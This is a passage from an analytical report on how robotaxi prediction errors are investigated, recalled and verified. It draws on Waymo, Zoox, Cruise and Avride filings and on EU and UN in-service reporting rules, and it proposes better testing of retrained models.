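A crash involving a hidden pedestrian is harder to classify. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) mentions that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Until the sensors could detect the child, the model had no track to use in forecasting a path. But the surroundings made it likely that some child would appear,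 so investigators can reasonably ask whether the car was going slowly enough. The EU's requirement for anticipatory behaviour explicitly covers this situation.

Waymo's two largest recalls of 2026 concerned road conditions. One covered 3,791 vehicles that might drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026), and the other covered 3,871 that might enter closed motorway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). In July, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) dealt with reduced visibility near emergency scenes. By these figures, a prediction error shared by Waymo's whole fleet would now affect nearly nine times as many cars as the 2024 recall did.

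The public summary of Avride's recall describes what the cars did but not what type of error caused it. A car that changes lanes into another vehicle may have failed to detect it, predicted that it would slow down, or accepted too small a gap. NHTSA can ask for logs that distinguish these errors, but other developers cannot tell from the summary whether to check their sensors or their forecasts.

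### In-service reporting under EU and UN rules

Under the EU's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer must notify the authorities promptly of serious collisions, report within a month any problems that need a remedy, and submit a yearly report on how the system performs. The yearly report must show whether performance on the road matches what the manufacturer claimed before approval. The approval authority can use it to check the assumptions in the safety case, which American crash reports do not make possible.

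The EU definition of a reportable occurrence is also wider. It includes emergency manoeuvres to avoid a collision, so a turn in which the automated car braked hard after a wrong forecast could appear in the yearly report even if nobody was hit. But reporting still depends on the manufacturer recognising the event. If the oncoming driver did all the braking, the automated car's software may have recorded a normal turn. To find such cases, the manufacturer would have to search its logs for other drivers braking hard near its cars, and the regulation does not set a threshold for that.

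Both sets of UN rules also require the manufacturer to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. The UN and EU duties help in evaluating prediction only if the company keeps the forecasts. Investigators can tell from logged positions and speeds that a car turned in front of another, but they also need the probability the model gave at that moment to the car going straight. Storing this continuously for every road user would take a lot of space, but storing it only for the few seconds around each hard brake by any nearby vehicle would take much less and cover most of the cases that matter.

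Few automated vehicles operate in the EU, so these duties have produced little evidence so far. The American reports are narrower, but they come from fleets that drive millions of miles a week.

### Checking a retrained model before release

Zoox's filing gives the most detailed public timetable of how a company checks a fix for a prediction error:

- On the day of the crash, Zoox stopped all driverless operations.
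- Two days later, simulation and analysis showed that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and Zoox resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds.
- On the third day it confirmed the cause, changed the software and began testing it in simulation and on cars with safety drivers.
- After a week the update passed the company's safety clearance process, and Zoox installed it over the next two days.

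Using simulation to support resuming service below 40 mph was sensible if the company had checked that its simulated cars edged forward and stopped as real ones do. At lower speeds, the robotaxi needs less room to recover from a bad forecast. The speed limit therefore reduced the harm a bad forecast could cause, but it did not correct the model, which may still have been overconfident at those speeds.

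Four days from a confirmed cause to safety clearance is very fast. That may be enough time to test a narrow change thoroughly in simulation, but it is hardly enough to learn much from road tests. Zoox did not publish how many situations it tested, what counted as a pass, or whether it retrained the model or added a rule.

If a model overestimates the probability that cars edging forward will pull out, the simplest fix is to lower that probability everywhere. The robotaxi would then cope better with drivers who stop and worse with those who pull out. To detect this, testers need recordings of both kinds of driver and should score the two groups separately.

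Testers also have to check whether an update makes other decisions worse. They can run the old and new versions on the same recorded junction approaches and examine every case in which the decision changes. Suppose the two versions disagree in 500 of 200,000 approaches, and engineers judge the new decision better in 350 and worse in 150. The average has improved, but if 140 of the 150 involve articulated buses, the update has a fault like the one Cruise released in January 2023. Recorded traffic is adequate for this comparison because only the first differing decision matters. The comparison can reveal such a fault only if the recordings include articulated buses that brake after their rear section has blocked the view of the front.

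Companies often release new software to part of the fleet first. This limits the harm from a bad update but is a poor way to find rare errors. Cruise's bus fault caused one crash in 70 days across a fleet that had reached 300 cars. One crash is very weak evidence of the typical rate, but at that rate a trial on a tenth of the fleet would have taken about 700 days on average to produce the first crash. Counting wrong forecasts during the trial would be far quicker than waiting for collisions.

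A company can also run the new model in the background of cars that the old version still controls, and compare its forecasts with what happens next. This "shadow" test uses real traffic without adding risk. Other drivers are responding to the old version's driving, though, so the results are less reliable if the new version would make the car noticeably bolder or more hesitant.

### What recall filings leave out

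NHTSA's form has a space for the cause of the defect. In both Cruise filings and the 2024 Waymo filing, the entry is "NR" (not reported). Zoox filled it in for the April 2025 case, but largely repeated its description of the defect. None of the four filings explains why the model made the forecast, for example whether its training data contained too few towed vehicles or it relied too heavily on lane markings.

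The filings contain even less about the evidence for the fix. Cruise stated in both cases that the scenario "would not recur". Replaying the original crash would show only that the new software handles one car at 40 mph in one lane. For a convincing test, a company would vary the speed, the lane and the moment when the other driver changes direction, and report how often the new version still crashed. NHTSA has declined to require independent verification of crash reports, partly because it would delay them. That argument is weaker for recalls, because companies have usually filed them days or weeks after installing the remedy.

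Recalls are also a biased sample of prediction errors. All four of these began with a collision, so they leave out every error where another driver prevented the crash. They probably overrepresent errors that are easy to describe. A failure to predict the motion of a pickup towed backwards is easy to explain in a filing. A model that gives oncoming cars a 2% chance of going straight when the true figure is 4% may cause more crashes, without any one of them looking like the result of a defect. The number of recalls is a poor guide to which company is safest, because a company that searches its data and reports problems early, as Zoox did with its lane crossings, will have more recalls.

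The filings are most useful as a source of tests. Each describes a real situation that a competent developer failed to handle, in enough detail for others to simulate it. A regulator could ask every company to run its current software on variations of each case and report the results. Companies could then check for known problems, such as the one with the articulated bus, without first having to discover them on their own.
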